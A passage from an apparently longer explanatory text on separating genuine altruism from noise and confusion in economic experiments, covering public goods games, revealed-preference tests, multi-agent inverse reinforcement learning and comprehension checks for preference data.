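The person may also get a warm glow worth w dollars from giving, which makes the log odds (a·g + w − c)/μ. Changing only the stranger's gain then isn't enough, because two rates of giving can't determine the three unknowns a, w and μ. The rates of 20% and 60% fit a = 0.19, μ = $3.15 and no warm glow, but they also fit a = 0.12, μ = $2 and a warm glow worth $3.64. Lowering the cost to $5 while the stranger gets $30 distinguishes these explanations, since a person with the first set of values would give 55% of the time and a person with the second would give 75% of the time.

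An experimenter therefore has to change the cost and the benefit independently, which the standard public goods game does not allow. If a dollar in the pot pays every player 75 cents instead of 50, the giver loses 25 cents instead of 50, and everyone else gains more. Selfish players who make mistakes will give more because each mistake loses them less money, and altruistic players will give more because their gifts do more good.

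### Ten games with separate returns

Goeree and colleagues solved this by setting the return to the giver separately from the return to the other players. In their experiment, 32 students at the Universities of South Carolina and Virginia each made ten decisions in groups of two or four. For each decision, a student had 25 tokens, worth 5 cents each if kept. A token put in a shared pot returned 2 or 4 cents to the giver and between 2 and 12 cents to each of the other players. Students learned nothing about what the others had done, so they could not build a reputation or reciprocate. A ten-sided die picked the one decision that counted for money.

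The researchers estimated a and μ by finding the pair of values that made the 320 choices most probable. For any given pair, they used the logit formula to calculate the probability of each choice, then multiplied these probabilities to get the probability of the whole set. The best estimates were a = 0.10 (standard error 0.01) and μ = 19 cents (standard error 3 cents).

The prediction for one two-player game is easy to reproduce. Each token given away returns 2 cents to the giver and 6 cents to the other player. Giving a token costs the giver a net 3 cents, and the other player's gain is worth 0.10 × 6 = 0.6 cents to the giver, so each token given away lowers the giver's utility by 2.4 cents. The probability of giving x tokens is proportional to exp(−2.4x/19). Giving nothing is the most likely choice, at about 12%, and the chance of giving all 25 tokens is about 0.5%. The predicted average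 is 6.4 tokens, and the students gave an average of 7.7.

If a is set to zero and μ stays at 19 cents, each token given lowers utility by 3 cents, and the average gift falls only to 5.4 tokens. Noise alone would produce most of the giving the model predicts in this game. Under the model, all 6.4 tokens are error, because even a person who values a stranger's dollar at 10 cents does best here by giving nothing.

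Noise raises giving in the first game, but it lowers giving when the returns are 4 cents to the giver and 12 cents to the other player. Giving a token now costs 1 cent and produces 1.2 cents' worth of satisfaction, so the best choice under the fitted weights is to give everything. The model predicts 13.1 tokens, and the students gave 14.5. Holding back is the mistake here, though a small one, since keeping all 25 tokens loses only 5 cents of utility. A designer who treats noise as excess generosity and adjusts every gift downward would make the error in this second game worse.

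The same formula gives a prediction for each of the ten games:

| Players | Return to giver (cents) | Return to each other player (cents) | Average tokens given | Predicted, a = 0.10 | Predicted, a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 7.7 | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 4.9 | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 10.5 | 9.1 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 6.7 | 10.2 | 9.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 12.4 | 10.7 | 9.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 11.7 | 11.3 | 9.6 |
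| 2 | 4 | 12 | 14.5 | 13.1 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 10.7 | 11.3 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 10.6 | 13.1 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 14.3 | 14.8 | 9.6 |

The last column contains only two values because selfish players respond only to their own cost. The students gave more when their own cost fell, as we would expect from noise. But their giving also ranged from 6.7 to 14.5 tokens among the games with the same cost of 1 cent, which noise cannot explain. The model is far off in one game, where it predicts 10.2 tokens and the students gave 6.7.

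Warm glow does not explain the variation either, since it doesn't depend on what others receive. When Goeree and colleagues replaced altruism with warm glow in their model, the students' choices became about 7,000 times less probable. When they included both, the estimated warm glow was indistinguishable from zero.

### Where a single weight fails

In the linear model, giving 6 cents to one person is as good as giving 2 cents to each of three people, but the students gave 7.7 tokens in the first case and 4.9 in the second. They showed the same preference for helping one person in the two other pairs of games with equal totals. Goeree and colleagues also fitted a curved utility function, in which concern for others does not grow in proportion to their total gain. It predicts 6.7 and 5.6 tokens for the first pair, a difference that is in the right direction but too small. In a further experiment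 with 12 students and groups of up to 12, the curved function predicted giving well, while the linear one overestimated the effect of a larger group.

This matters if a system learns a person's weight from small gifts and applies it to large ones. A constant weight of 0.10 would imply that the person should give up $50,000 of savings to bring half a million strangers slightly more than a dollar each. Very few people would agree to that, even among those who had willingly given away a few cents on the same terms. An estimate of a is safest to use near the costs, benefits and group sizes at which the person made the choices.

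A single pair of values also leaves out differences between people. When the researchers estimated a separate weight for each student, the weights ran from about −0.5 to 0.45, with an average of 0.12. Only one of the negative weights was statistically distinguishable from zero. The common noise scale fell only from 19 to 17 cents, so differences in how much students cared explain little of the noise. This analysis excludes the three students who gave nothing in any game, because a range of weights would fit their choices. To measure how much such a person cares, an observer has to make giving cheaper or more useful until they start to give.

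The model can account for some patterns in individual students' giving but not others. In the two-player games where giving a token cost 1 cent, one Virginia student gave 3, 10, 15 and 23 tokens as the other player's return rose from 2 cents to 4, 6 and 12. That pattern is hard to attribute to confusion. A student in South Carolina gave all 25 tokens in the two games where a token returned 4 cents to everybody, and ten or fewer in each of the other eight. That student may have had a rule about giving when everyone benefits equally, or may have found those two games easier to understand. A model with only a and μ can't represent either explanation, so it counts the pattern as noise.

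### Testing whether gifts are consistent

Researchers can test whether a person's gifts are consistent without first choosing a formula for altruism or noise. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) tested whether any stable set of preferences could have produced the gifts people make. They had 176 economics students divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous student, at exchange rates that changed from one decision to the next. In one decision, a student divided 60 tokens, each worth 1 point if kept and 2 points if given away, at 10 cents a point. Most students made eight such decisions, and 34 made 11.

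GARP stands for the generalized axiom of revealed preference. A person reveals a preference for split A over split B by choosing A when B was also available. Such preferences can form a chain, such as A over B on one occasion and B over C on another. The person violates the axiom if they then choose C when they could have had A with money to spare. The economist Hal Varian showed that choices from budgets like these satisfy the axiom exactly when some well-behaved utility function could have produced them.

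Suppose a student divides 60 tokens between herself and another person, and each token is worth 10 cents if she keeps it and 20 cents if she gives it away. She keeps $5 and gives $2, although she could have kept $2 and given $8. She then divides another 60 tokens, each worth 20 cents to keep and 10 cents to give. This time she keeps $2 and gives $5, although she could have kept $5 and given $3.50. Her first choice implies that she prefers keeping $5 and giving $2 to keeping $2 and giving $5, because she turned down a split that would have left her the same $2 and given the other person $8. Her second choice implies the opposite preference, because she turned down a split that would have left her $5 and given the other person more than $2. No fixed concern for the other person, however strong or weak, explains both choices.

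Of the 176 students, 18 contradicted themselves. For 14 of them, a tiny change in their choices would have removed the contradiction, and only three had serious violations. Andreoni and Miller then simulated people who chose at random, and found that 78% violated the axiom over eight decisions and 95% over 11. Random choice is therefore a poor explanation of the students' gifts. The test is worse at detecting moderate noise, because a person who usually gives about the same amount but occasionally gives a few tokens too many will often pass. Each student made each decision only once, so the experiment could not measure how much their choices would vary if they repeated a decision.

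Andreoni and Miller conclude that altruism is rational, meaning that the gifts fit a well-behaved preference ordering. A person's choices can be consistent in this sense even if the person doesn't approve of them. A man who always splits the money equally because he dreads looking mean will pass this test of consistency, even if he wishes every time that he had kept more. So will Carl, whose planner adds the same weight to other people's gains in every choice. The 40 students who kept everything passed too, so the test does not favour generosity over selfishness.

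Failing the test shows that two choices contradict each other, but it does not show which one to treat as a mistake. The student in the example may have given too little the first time or too much the second.

In the experiment, 25 students always split the money equally between themselves and the other person. To do so with 40 tokens that are each worth 3 points to keep and 1 point to give, a student has to give away 30 tokens. When the values are reversed, 10 tokens are enough. These students therefore gave away more tokens when giving cost more and achieved less, which looks perverse if the only reason to give is the other person's gain. The model with a and μ has a single altruism weight, so a system that fitted it would have to treat much of this behaviour as error, although the students were following a principle exactly. By contrast, 11 students gave each token to whoever would get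 more from it, as people who valued both payoffs equally would do.

People sometimes give up money in ways that also leave the other person with less. In another part of the experiment, the number of tokens each person held was fixed, and the 34 students who had made 11 decisions chose how much every token would be worth, from nothing to 10 cents. If the student had 10 tokens and the other person had 130, a value of 10 cents would pay them $1 and $13, while a value of 6 cents would pay them 60 cents and $7.80. Eight of the 34 students chose less than the maximum at least once, mostly when the other person had more tokens. An observer who saw only that these students had given up money might infer that they were altruistic.

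### Telling altruism from a dislike of inequality

Giving alone is poor evidence of altruism because it can also come from a dislike of inequality. When a person with $10 gives $1 to somebody who has nothing, the recipient gains a dollar and the gap between them shrinks by two. The giver may care about the recipient's gain or dislike being so far ahead. Standard giving experiments divide a fixed sum, so helping the other person and reducing the gap always go together for a giver who starts ahead. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, warn that "inferring altruism from giving alone is unreliable", because the answer depends on what else the analyst includes in the model.

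Other choices distinguish the two motives. If a person gets 3 points either way and decides whether the other person gets 3 or 5, they will pick 5 if they value the other person's gain and 3 if they only dislike inequality. If the options for the other person are 1 and 3, they will pick 3 with either motive, so that choice doesn't help an observer tell the motives apart.

Stanley and colleagues drew each payoff at random from 1 to 5 points, which gives 625 possible choices between two pairs of payoffs. In their experiment, 73 students took turns choosing and predicting what others would choose. The researchers used a Bayesian model to describe how people learn each other's values. The model starts with a probability for every combination of weights a chooser might place on things such as their own payoff, the other person's payoff and inequality. After each choice, it multiplies each probability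 by the chance that someone with those weights would make that choice under the logit rule, then rescales the results to add up to one.

The researchers first tested this on 945 simulated pairs, with an artificial observer watching an artificial chooser for 24 rounds. Over the last three rounds, the correlation between true and inferred altruism was 0.93 to 0.95 for the least noisy third of choosers and 0.80 to 0.84 for the noisiest third. Noise slows learning, but it did not prevent it in these simulations. However, the artificial choosers followed the logit rule, and an observer cannot count on real people to do the same.

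When Stanley and colleagues fitted the students' own choices, they left out students with negative weights and found that the rest valued their own payoff about nine times as much as the other person's, a weight of about 0.11. This weight measures something different from the 0.10 in the public goods games, because the newer model has separate terms for being ahead and being behind, so the similarity between the two figures does not confirm the earlier one.

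The average fitted weights for all the students were 0.68 on their own payoff, 0.05 on the other person's, 0.26 against being ahead and 0.02 against being behind. If we ignore the model's exponents, a point for the other person is worth roughly 0.7 of one's own points to a student who is ahead, but only about 0.05 to a student who is behind. The same students would therefore seem very generous in an experiment that always put them ahead and almost selfish in one that always put them behind. A system that estimates one altruism weight for a person should also record whether the people they helped were better or worse off than they were.

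About 11% of the students had a negative weight on their own payoff, which Stanley and colleagues read as masochism or self-sacrifice. Self-sacrifice is a doubtful reading, because someone with a negative weight would choose 1 point over 5 even when the other person gets 3 points either way, so nobody benefits from the loss. The students had eight seconds for each choice and received course credit instead of money. A student who mixed up the two players' numbers, or cared little about the points, could have produced the same result. The researchers used comprehension checks, so confusion is only one possible explanation.

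### Changing the company

In these experiments the observer knows what each person stands to gain, because the experimenter set the payoffs. Elsewhere, an observer often has to infer at once both what people enjoy and how much they care about each other. Suppose Maya keeps passing ingredients to Omar, who cooks them. She may enjoy this, or she may dislike it and do it because Omar loves to cook.

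Villin and Dimitrakakis address this problem with inverse reinforcement learning for several people at once. The reward that guides a person's behaviour in a group is

R = r + a × (average r of the others in the group)

where r is a person's intrinsic reward, meaning what they would get out of the situation if they cared about nobody else. The observer knows none of these rewards or weights and sees only what people do. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a single observed equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by acting differently alone, may fit many different sets of rewards.

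Watching Maya with a second partner helps show whether she passes ingredients because she enjoys it or because she cares about her partner. Suppose the noise scale is 1 and we already know that receiving ingredients is worth 4 to Omar and 1 to Lena, who doesn't much like cooking. Maya passes ingredients 73% of the time when she works with Omar, so the log odds are 1 and r + 4a = 1. This fits if she enjoys passing and doesn't care about Omar (r = 1, a = 0). It fits equally well if she dislikes passing but gives Omar's pleasure half the weight of her own (r = −1, a = 0.5). With Lena, she passes ingredients only 38% of the time, so r + a = −0.5. The only solution to both equations is r = −1 and a = 0.5, which is the second explanation.

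The general problem is harder because the observer must also infer Omar's and Lena's rewards, and because acts have delayed consequences. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that it can still be solved. In their main theorem, n + 1 people play in groups of n, and the observer sees each person in two groups. The observer can determine every person's altruism weight exactly, and their intrinsic rewards up to a constant, if and only if the two groups differ enough, as defined in the theorem. For three cooks who work in pairs, three pairings are enough.

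Whether the two groups are different enough depends on how situations follow from acts. For each act a person can take, let T be the table of probabilities of moving from each situation to each possible next one, given how the companions behave. Each act then gives a matrix I − γT, where I is the identity matrix and γ is the discount factor. Stacking these matrices for all the acts, and placing the stacks for the two groups side by side, gives a combined matrix. With S possible situations, this matrix must have rank 2S − 1, meaning that 2S − 1 of its 2S columns are independent.

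The condition concerns reward shaping, which uses one number for each situation, so two groups give 2S numbers to adjust. A rank of 2S − 1 means that only a constant adjustment remains possible in both groups. If Lena and Omar behaved identically, the two halves of the matrix would be the same, and seeing Maya with both of them would reveal nothing new.

Once the condition rules out shaping, the observer can't make up for a wrong altruism weight by adjusting the rewards in the model. If the observer overestimates how much Maya cares, the model adds reward for whatever her companions enjoy, and the amount added differs between groups. Her intrinsic reward has to be the same in both groups, so no single change to it can cancel the error. Changing the companions' rewards instead would make the model fit their own behaviour in other groups less well.

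### What the simulations found

Villin and Dimitrakakis tested the idea on randomly generated three-player games with 512 situations and five possible actions. Four simulated agents, with altruism weights ranging from −5 to 5, played in four different groups of three. They scaled the errors so that random guessing would score 1.

| Method | Error in altruism, several groups | Error in altruism, one group |
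|---|---|---|
| Main method, which first infers how the agents play and then which rewards would make that play nearly optimal | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Rival method, which assumes that everyone follows the logit rule in response to everyone else | 0.040 | 0.059 |

Both columns use the same total amount of data, so the difference comes from the variety of company. The main method's error was about 15 times as large with one group as with several. The rival method, which Villin and Dimitrakakis also developed, lost little accuracy with only one group, probably in part because the simulated agents followed the logit rule, as the method assumes. In games with four players it was less reliable, and its errors grew with more data. Two existing methods, which can only learn from one group, had errors of 0.855 and 3.313, so one did little better than guessing and the other did much worse.

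In a second simulation, three chefs, all slightly hostile to each other, worked in pairs in a small kitchen. After the system inferred what each chef wanted, the researchers replaced one chef with an artificial partner that they could set to any level of altruism. When the partner used the rewards that the main method had inferred from all three pairings, making it more altruistic helped the remaining chef almost as much as if it had used the true rewards. With rewards from one of the existing methods, more altruism did not help the chef and sometimes made things worse, because that method had treated the effects of the chefs' hostility as things they enjoyed.

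No humans took part in these tests, and the theory makes assumptions that people will often violate. The theorem requires that everyone responds to everyone else according to the logit rule and that the observer knows the noise scale. The main method relaxes these requirements, but it still assumes that people play close to their best. If Maya passes fewer ingredients to Lena because Lena's station is awkward to reach and Maya hasn't noticed a better route, the system may attribute the difference to Maya's values.

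The theory also assumes that people know what the others want. Maya may pass less to Lena because she wrongly thinks Lena hates cooking, so her behaviour would be little evidence of how much she cares. Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023), in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, drop this assumption and model team members who learn each other's goals by watching. This suits new colleagues better, but the observer must infer what each person believed as well as what they valued.

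The assumption most likely to fail for self-sacrifice is that a person's altruism weight is the same whoever they are with. People do more for their friends and children than for strangers. If Maya passes more to Omar because she is fond of him, a system that assumes a constant weight will wrongly attribute the difference to how much each partner enjoys cooking. Watching her with Omar on a task he doesn't enjoy would help, since her fondness would be the same but he would gain less from her help.

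## Designing choices in which confusion shows

Varying the prices and the partners separates altruism from random error, but many misunderstandings are not random. Suppose a token put in a shared pot pays 2 cents to the giver and 6 cents to another player, while a token kept is worth 5 cents. A player who misreads the rules and thinks she gets all 8 cents will give. If the other player's return falls to 2 cents, she will think a gift pays her only 4 cents, and she will stop. At every price she makes the same choice as someone who understands the game and has an altruism weight of 1, so a system will fit a weight of 1 to her even though she wants only money for herself. To detect the mistake, an experimenter needs to include a decision where misunderstanding the game and caring about others lead to different choices.

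### Taking away the reason to be kind

In *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, Andreoni (1995) compared two ways of paying players in a public goods game. Forty students played the ordinary game for ten rounds, in groups of five that changed every round. Each student had 60 tokens a round. A token was worth 1 cent to a student who kept it, or half a cent to every member of the group if the student gave it. Another 40 students played by the same rules, but Andreoni paid them by rank. The player with the highest earnings in the group received 95 cents for the round, and the others received 87, 80, 73 and 65 cents.

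Players paid by rank still do best by giving nothing, but cooperation cannot make their group richer because the total payout is fixed. In the ordinary game, a giver loses half a cent per token and the others gain 2 cents between them, so giving makes sense for anyone with an altruism weight above 0.25. Under payment by rank, the others gain only what the giver loses, so giving makes sense only for someone with a weight above 1. Andreoni therefore treated players who still gave as confused.

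Seeing their rank might itself change people's behaviour, by making them competitive or by making the incentives clearer. A third group of 40 students therefore saw their rank but received their ordinary earnings.

| Condition | Average share of tokens given | Average share of players who gave something |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | 44% | 72% |
| Ordinary pay, rank shown | 23% | 57% |
| Pay by rank | 13% | 26% |

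The last two conditions differ only in how players earned money, so Andreoni attributes the gap between them to people who understood the incentives and gave out of kindness. Averaged over the rounds, kindness accounts for 43% of the cooperative choices in the ordinary game and confusion for 33%. The remaining 23% disappeared when players saw their rank, and either kindness or confusion could have caused them. Kindness therefore explains between 43% and 67% of cooperative choices, which Andreoni rounds to about half.

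This calculation counts a gift of one token the same as a gift of 60. Measured in tokens, confusion accounts for about 28% of the giving in the ordinary game and kindness for about 23%, while nearly half remains unclassified. The estimate of one half is therefore much less secure for the amount given than for the number of people who give.

Confusion also declined quickly, accounting for 81% of cooperative choices in the first round, 27% in the fifth and 14% in the tenth. Kindness rose at first and then fell, perhaps because players who had worked out the game tried cooperating and gave up when others did not join in. A system that learns from people's first encounter with an unfamiliar choice will learn from the choices most affected by confusion.

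Andreoni's method probably overstates confusion, because payment by rank gives players one more rule to understand and because the method misclassifies as confused anyone who still gives out of kindness. For example, it counted as confused a student paid by rank who gave nothing for five rounds and then gave everything, explaining that he wanted to "give others a chance".

In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (2002), Houser and Kurzban removed the beneficiaries instead. At the University of Arizona, 20 students played in groups of four, and 32 others each played with three computers. Before every choice, the students playing with computers saw how many tokens the computers would give, and they knew they couldn't change it. They still gave 28.6% of their tokens, compared with 52.8% among students who played with people. Houser and Kurzban divide the first figure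 by the second and attribute 54% of giving in the ordinary game to confusion.

Participants playing with computers gave 46% of their tokens in the first round and 14% in the last, while those playing with people gave 62% and 51%. The difference, which Houser and Kurzban attribute to social motives, grew from 16 to 37 percentage points, and they conclude that falling confusion explains the whole decline in giving. Andreoni had attributed part of it to kind people becoming disappointed. The data on play with people come from only five groups, each of which stayed together throughout, so they are weak evidence against him on this point.

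Houser and Kurzban's method probably understates confusion, because a player who already knows what the others will do has an easier problem. But it could overstate confusion if some students gave to the computers to save the experimenters money or to avoid looking greedy.

Neither experiment measures the kind of error that preference inference needs to identify, because some confused players would have given even if they had understood the game. Suppose 50 of 100 players misunderstand the game and give, and 20 of those 50 would still give to other people after a correct explanation. Subtracting one condition from the other yields 50 gifts from confused players, but only 30 of those gifts were errors.

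### Contributions that hurt everyone

Comparing groups shows how common confusion is, but not which contributions came from it. An observer of the ordinary game cannot identify those contributions, because any amount above zero helps somebody. Recalde, Riedl and Vesterlund (2018), in *Error-Prone Inference from Response Time*, designed games in which some contributions help nobody.

Each player in a group of four had $10 and contributed a whole number of dollars. Every dollar contributed brought each of the other three players 25 cents. The contributor also received a private return, which was high for the first few dollars and low after that. The game had two versions. A player earned most by contributing $3 in the low version and $7 in the high version. In both versions, the group earned most if everyone contributed $9. Contributing less than the selfish optimum costs both the player and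 the others money. A contribution of $5 therefore looks generous in the low version, but in the high version it leaves all four players poorer than $7 would.

In the first experiment, 13 of the 80 students in the low version and 12 of the 80 in the high version contributed $5. When Recalde and colleagues excluded the students who had picked the selfish optimum, they could not distinguish the contributions in the two versions. Much of the apparent generosity in the low version therefore probably came from students who had not worked out the payoffs.

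Earlier researchers had found that people who decide quickly give more in the ordinary game, and some took this as a sign that generosity is intuitive. Recalde and colleagues checked whether the pattern survived a change in the optimum. They ran the test three ways, with these average contributions:

| Experiment | Fast, optimum $3 | Fast, optimum $7 | Slow, optimum $3 | Slow, optimum $7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
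| Students choose at their own pace | $5.54 | $6.08 | $4.56 | $7.05 |
| Same, but contributing the tenth dollar also hurts everyone | $6.22 | $6.00 | $5.00 | $6.89 |
| Time limit or compulsory wait | $5.85 | $5.55 | $5.43 | $7.38 |

Fast choosers gave more than slow ones when the selfish optimum was low and less when it was high. Moving the optimum by $4 changed the slow choosers' average by about $2 and barely affected the fast choosers. In the first experiment, 33 students contributed less than the optimum, and 73% of them had decided faster than the median time of 41.5 seconds.

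People who choose quickly at their own pace may differ from those who take their time, so in the third experiment the researchers gave some students at most 35 seconds and made others wait at least that long. The hurried students made about two-thirds of the mistakes. The complicated payoff tables may have caused some errors, so the researchers also ran a simpler game with constant returns, in which giving everything was best for the giver and for everyone else. Fast choosers again gave less than slow ones. The experiments had 476 participants in all.

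Most of them also played ten more rounds. Among these 400 people, contributions that counted as mistakes fell from 30% of choices to 8.5%. Average contributions fell in the low version and rose in the high one, moving towards the selfish optimum in both. Disappointed kindness could explain the fall in average contributions but not the rise, while people correcting their mistakes would produce both.

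Some of these contributions may not be mistakes, because a spiteful person could choose one deliberately. Someone who contributes $5 instead of $7 in the high version leaves each of the other players 50 cents poorer, and people sometimes pay to make others poorer, as eight of Andreoni and Miller's 34 students did. But spite would not explain why hurried people make more of these choices or why most of them disappear with practice.

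### The dispute over how much cooperation is confusion

Much of the recent argument concerns conditional cooperators, people who give more when others give more. Many economists think these people care about fairness. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) challenged this view in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, reporting that people divide into the same behavioural types when they play with computers.

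In *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022), Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin repeated the test with 845 people. Each participant stated how much they would give for every average contribution their three partners might make, from 0 to 20 units. They did this once for human partners and once for computers that contributed at random. When playing with people, 76% of participants were conditional cooperators, compared with 69% when playing with computers. The average gift to computers was 89% as large as the average gift to people. Only 7% of participants responded to other people's gifts and gave the computers nothing, as fair-minded people who understood the game should.

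A form that asks for 21 separate answers may suggest to people that their answers should vary. Inertia is a less likely explanation, because when the researchers pre-filled every answer with zero for 64 participants, 70% of them changed some of the zeros to give money to computers.

Another experiment examined what people learn from as they play. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, had 616 people in Lausanne play nine rounds in fixed groups of four. After each round, some saw only their own earnings and others saw only what their partners had given. If people stop giving because their partners disappoint them, seeing partners' contributions should matter more than seeing earnings. Contributions fell from 49% to 18% among people who saw their earnings, but only from 47% to 29% among those who saw their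 partners' contributions. Another group saw no information, and its contributions did not fall significantly more slowly than those of people who saw their partners' contributions.

Showing people their earnings as well as their partners' gifts made contributions fall faster, although anyone who understood the rules could have calculated the earnings from the gifts. Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, reach a similar conclusion from data on 237 published games.

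When giving has declined and the experimenter unexpectedly announces that the game will start again, giving briefly recovers. Burton-Chellew (2022), in *The restart effect in social dilemmas shows humans are self-interested not altruistic*, found that this restart effect also occurs when the partners are computers programmed to replicate human decisions. The effect had seemed to show altruists giving their partners another chance, but he attributes it to self-interest combined with false beliefs about the payoffs.

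In *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023) gave about half of their 93 students in Munich an extra paragraph explaining that they would earn most by giving nothing, whatever the others did, and that the group would earn most if everyone gave everything. This design comes closer to measuring error than subtraction does, because it tests whether correct information changes the choice. In a single decision, the informed students gave an average of 8.0 of their 20 points and the others gave 9.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. Conditional cooperators made up 67% of the informed students and 60% of the rest.

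Someone who gives away 40% of their money just after reading that giving nothing pays best does not look misinformed. But some students may not have absorbed the extra paragraph, since it did not significantly improve scores on a quiz about the game (81% correct with it and 75% without). The sample was also small, and the results are compatible with anything from a fall in giving of about two-fifths to a rise of about one-sixth, so confusion could still explain a third of the gifts.

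In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained participants more thoroughly and then had them play with people or with computers. Participants gave significantly more when playing with people, and the mix of behavioural types also differed. They conclude that preferences about others, not confusion, play the crucial role in games between people.

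One of two critical letters that followed in the same journal, *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (Strømland, Koppel and colleagues, 2024), points out that the amount of confusion found in these experiments depends on how one asks about it. Wang and colleagues asked how much a player should contribute to earn the most if the others have contributed 30 units. The correct answer is zero, and only 2.5% of participants in one experiment and 4% in the other got it wrong. In the second experiment they also used the question from the 2016 study, which asks whether the contribution that earns a player the most depends on what the others contribute. The correct answer is no, and 74% got it wrong. A player who thinks her own contribution will encourage others to contribute in the same round might answer the first question correctly and the second wrongly.

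The second question is also an imperfect test. Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked a version of it at the end of their experiment, and only 153 of the 616 participants answered correctly. Of those 153, 75 had just given money to computers in the final task. Either they knew the rule and did not apply it, or they had other reasons for giving to computers.

In the other letter, *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) object that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with ordinary training, so the experiments cannot show that the extra training reduced confusion. They add that participants still gave substantial amounts to computers. In earlier research, they asked six questions about what is best for the player and for the group, and found substantial confusion about both. The amount of confusion changed when they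 described the same game as taking from a common pot instead of giving to it.

### Whether people treat computers as people

Wang and colleagues suggest that social norms may be the main reason people give to computers. If so, people still have a social motive when they play with computers, and experiments that assume otherwise overstate confusion. Burton-Chellew and colleagues cite a study in which people who agreed more strongly that they had treated computers "as if they were playing with humans" also gave them more. They reply that explaining the giving by social norms would not support the usual interpretation. If a habit of cooperating can misfire with a computer, it can also misfire in a one-off game with a stranger, so neither gift would be good evidence of what the person values.

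Norms alone do not easily explain why people give less to computers after gaining experience. In the Lausanne experiment, people gave computers 41% of their money before the main game and between 27% and 35% afterwards. Giving fell most among those who had seen their own earnings. Those earnings teach people who follow a norm nothing relevant to it, though they may abandon the norm once they see how much it costs them.

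Katuščák and Miklánek (2022), in *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?*, avoid the problem by using only human partners, who keep whatever they earn. In one version, participants stated how much they would give for each average contribution their partners might have chosen. In another, they did the same for each average of three random numbers unrelated to anyone's contribution. A concern for fairness gives no reason to respond to the random numbers, but participants gave more when the numbers were higher. The researchers estimate that confusion, together with the pull of irrelevant numbers, accounts for 59% of conditional cooperation, and for 45% among participants who understood the instructions well. Most of the rest appears to come from a dislike of inequality. These percentages concern how strongly people's gifts respond to the gifts of others, so they don't measure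 how much of all giving is a mistake.

People still give after being told that gifts cost them money, so confusion is not the whole explanation for cooperation. But people also respond to meaningless numbers and give money to machines, even after training, so confusion cannot be ruled out as part of the explanation. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012), which used a game with limited information, concluded that cooperation and its decline are not purely a product of confusion and learning.

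Wang and colleagues argue in *Reply to Strømland et al* that experimenters should minimise confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation. That reply and a similar one to Fosgaard and Wengström, both from 2024, appear to be the latest direct exchange, and no experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have settled the disagreement. A better test would randomly assign a large sample to ordinary or extra training, have everyone play with both people and computers, and ask both comprehension questions.

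### Building the checks into preference data

Designers who collect choices to train or test a system can borrow from all of these experiments. The simplest addition is a comprehension check, which should ask about the consequences for the recipient as well as the chooser. Asking people whether they understood is not enough. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, only 2.8% of participants reported not fully understanding the task, while most tests of understanding find far more confusion. Repeating a quiz until people pass is also unreliable, because they may memorize the answers without understanding the rule.

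A designer should record participants' answers to comprehension questions alongside their choices rather than delete everyone who fails. Deleting them removes people who are bad at arithmetic but would have given anyway, so generosity may be more or less common in the remaining sample than in the population.

The next check is to offer the same choice without a beneficiary. The screen, the buttons and the $10 cost stay the same, but nobody receives the $30. The three accounts of the person who gives up $10 on 20% of occasions, so that a stranger gets $30, then predict different results. If the person is selfish and erratic, they still give up the money 20% of the time. If they have an altruism weight of 0.2 and a noise scale of $2.89, they do so about 3% of the time, and if they have a weight of 0.3 and a noise scale of 72 cents, they almost never do. The designer has to state clearly in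 the instructions what happens to the money, since people may otherwise imagine that the researchers or a later participant will get it. This version removes warm glow along with concern for the stranger, so the designer still needs several prices to separate those two motives.

A designer can also include options that almost no coherent motive would lead a person to pick. Recalde and colleagues' harmful contributions nearly qualify, but a spiteful person might want to make them. A clearer example is an option that gives the chooser $5 and the other person $10, when the alternative gives each of them $10. It costs the chooser $5, leaves the other person's payoff unchanged and creates inequality, so selfish, generous, spiteful and fair-minded people should all reject it.

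Offering such options at different costs also helps the designer choose between error models. Suppose people pick the bad option 10% of the time when it costs them $1 and 3% of the time when it costs them $20. Logit choice alone cannot fit both rates, because a noise scale that gives 10% at $1 gives almost 0% at $20. A lapse rate of 6% with a noise scale of about 40 cents fits both, since random picks between two options are wrong half the time and so account for the 3%. The designer can then use this lapse rate, instead of a guess, when interpreting gifts of similar size made on the same screen.

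These checks catch slips and misunderstandings, but they do not distinguish Ruth, who values what other people gain, from Carl, whose planner adds a concern for others that is not among his values. Carl understands the payoffs, gives up nothing when no one else would benefit, and never picks the $5.

The designs of these experiments can be reused in other settings much more readily than their percentages can. Players in Lausanne had half a Swiss franc at stake in each decision, and Houser and Kurzban's students earned an average of $7.75 from the whole game. Burton-Chellew and Guérin note that studies with larger stakes have generally found little difference, but laboratory stakes are never close to those of giving up a kidney or a career. Andreoni adds that experiments remove most of the social ties that make people kind, so cooperation may be more common outside the laboratory. The finding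 that confusion causes half of cooperation comes from students playing an unfamiliar game for the first time, so a system should not use it as a starting estimate for a donor who has spent three months talking to surgeons.

However, raising the stakes does not remove every misunderstanding. The logit choice model makes serious mistakes rare because it assumes that the chooser knows how much she could lose. A woman who guarantees her brother's loan, thinking that the bank can pursue only him, may lose her house. A larger loan would help her avoid this mistake only if it led her to read the contract.

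## Checking whether the person stands by the sacrifice

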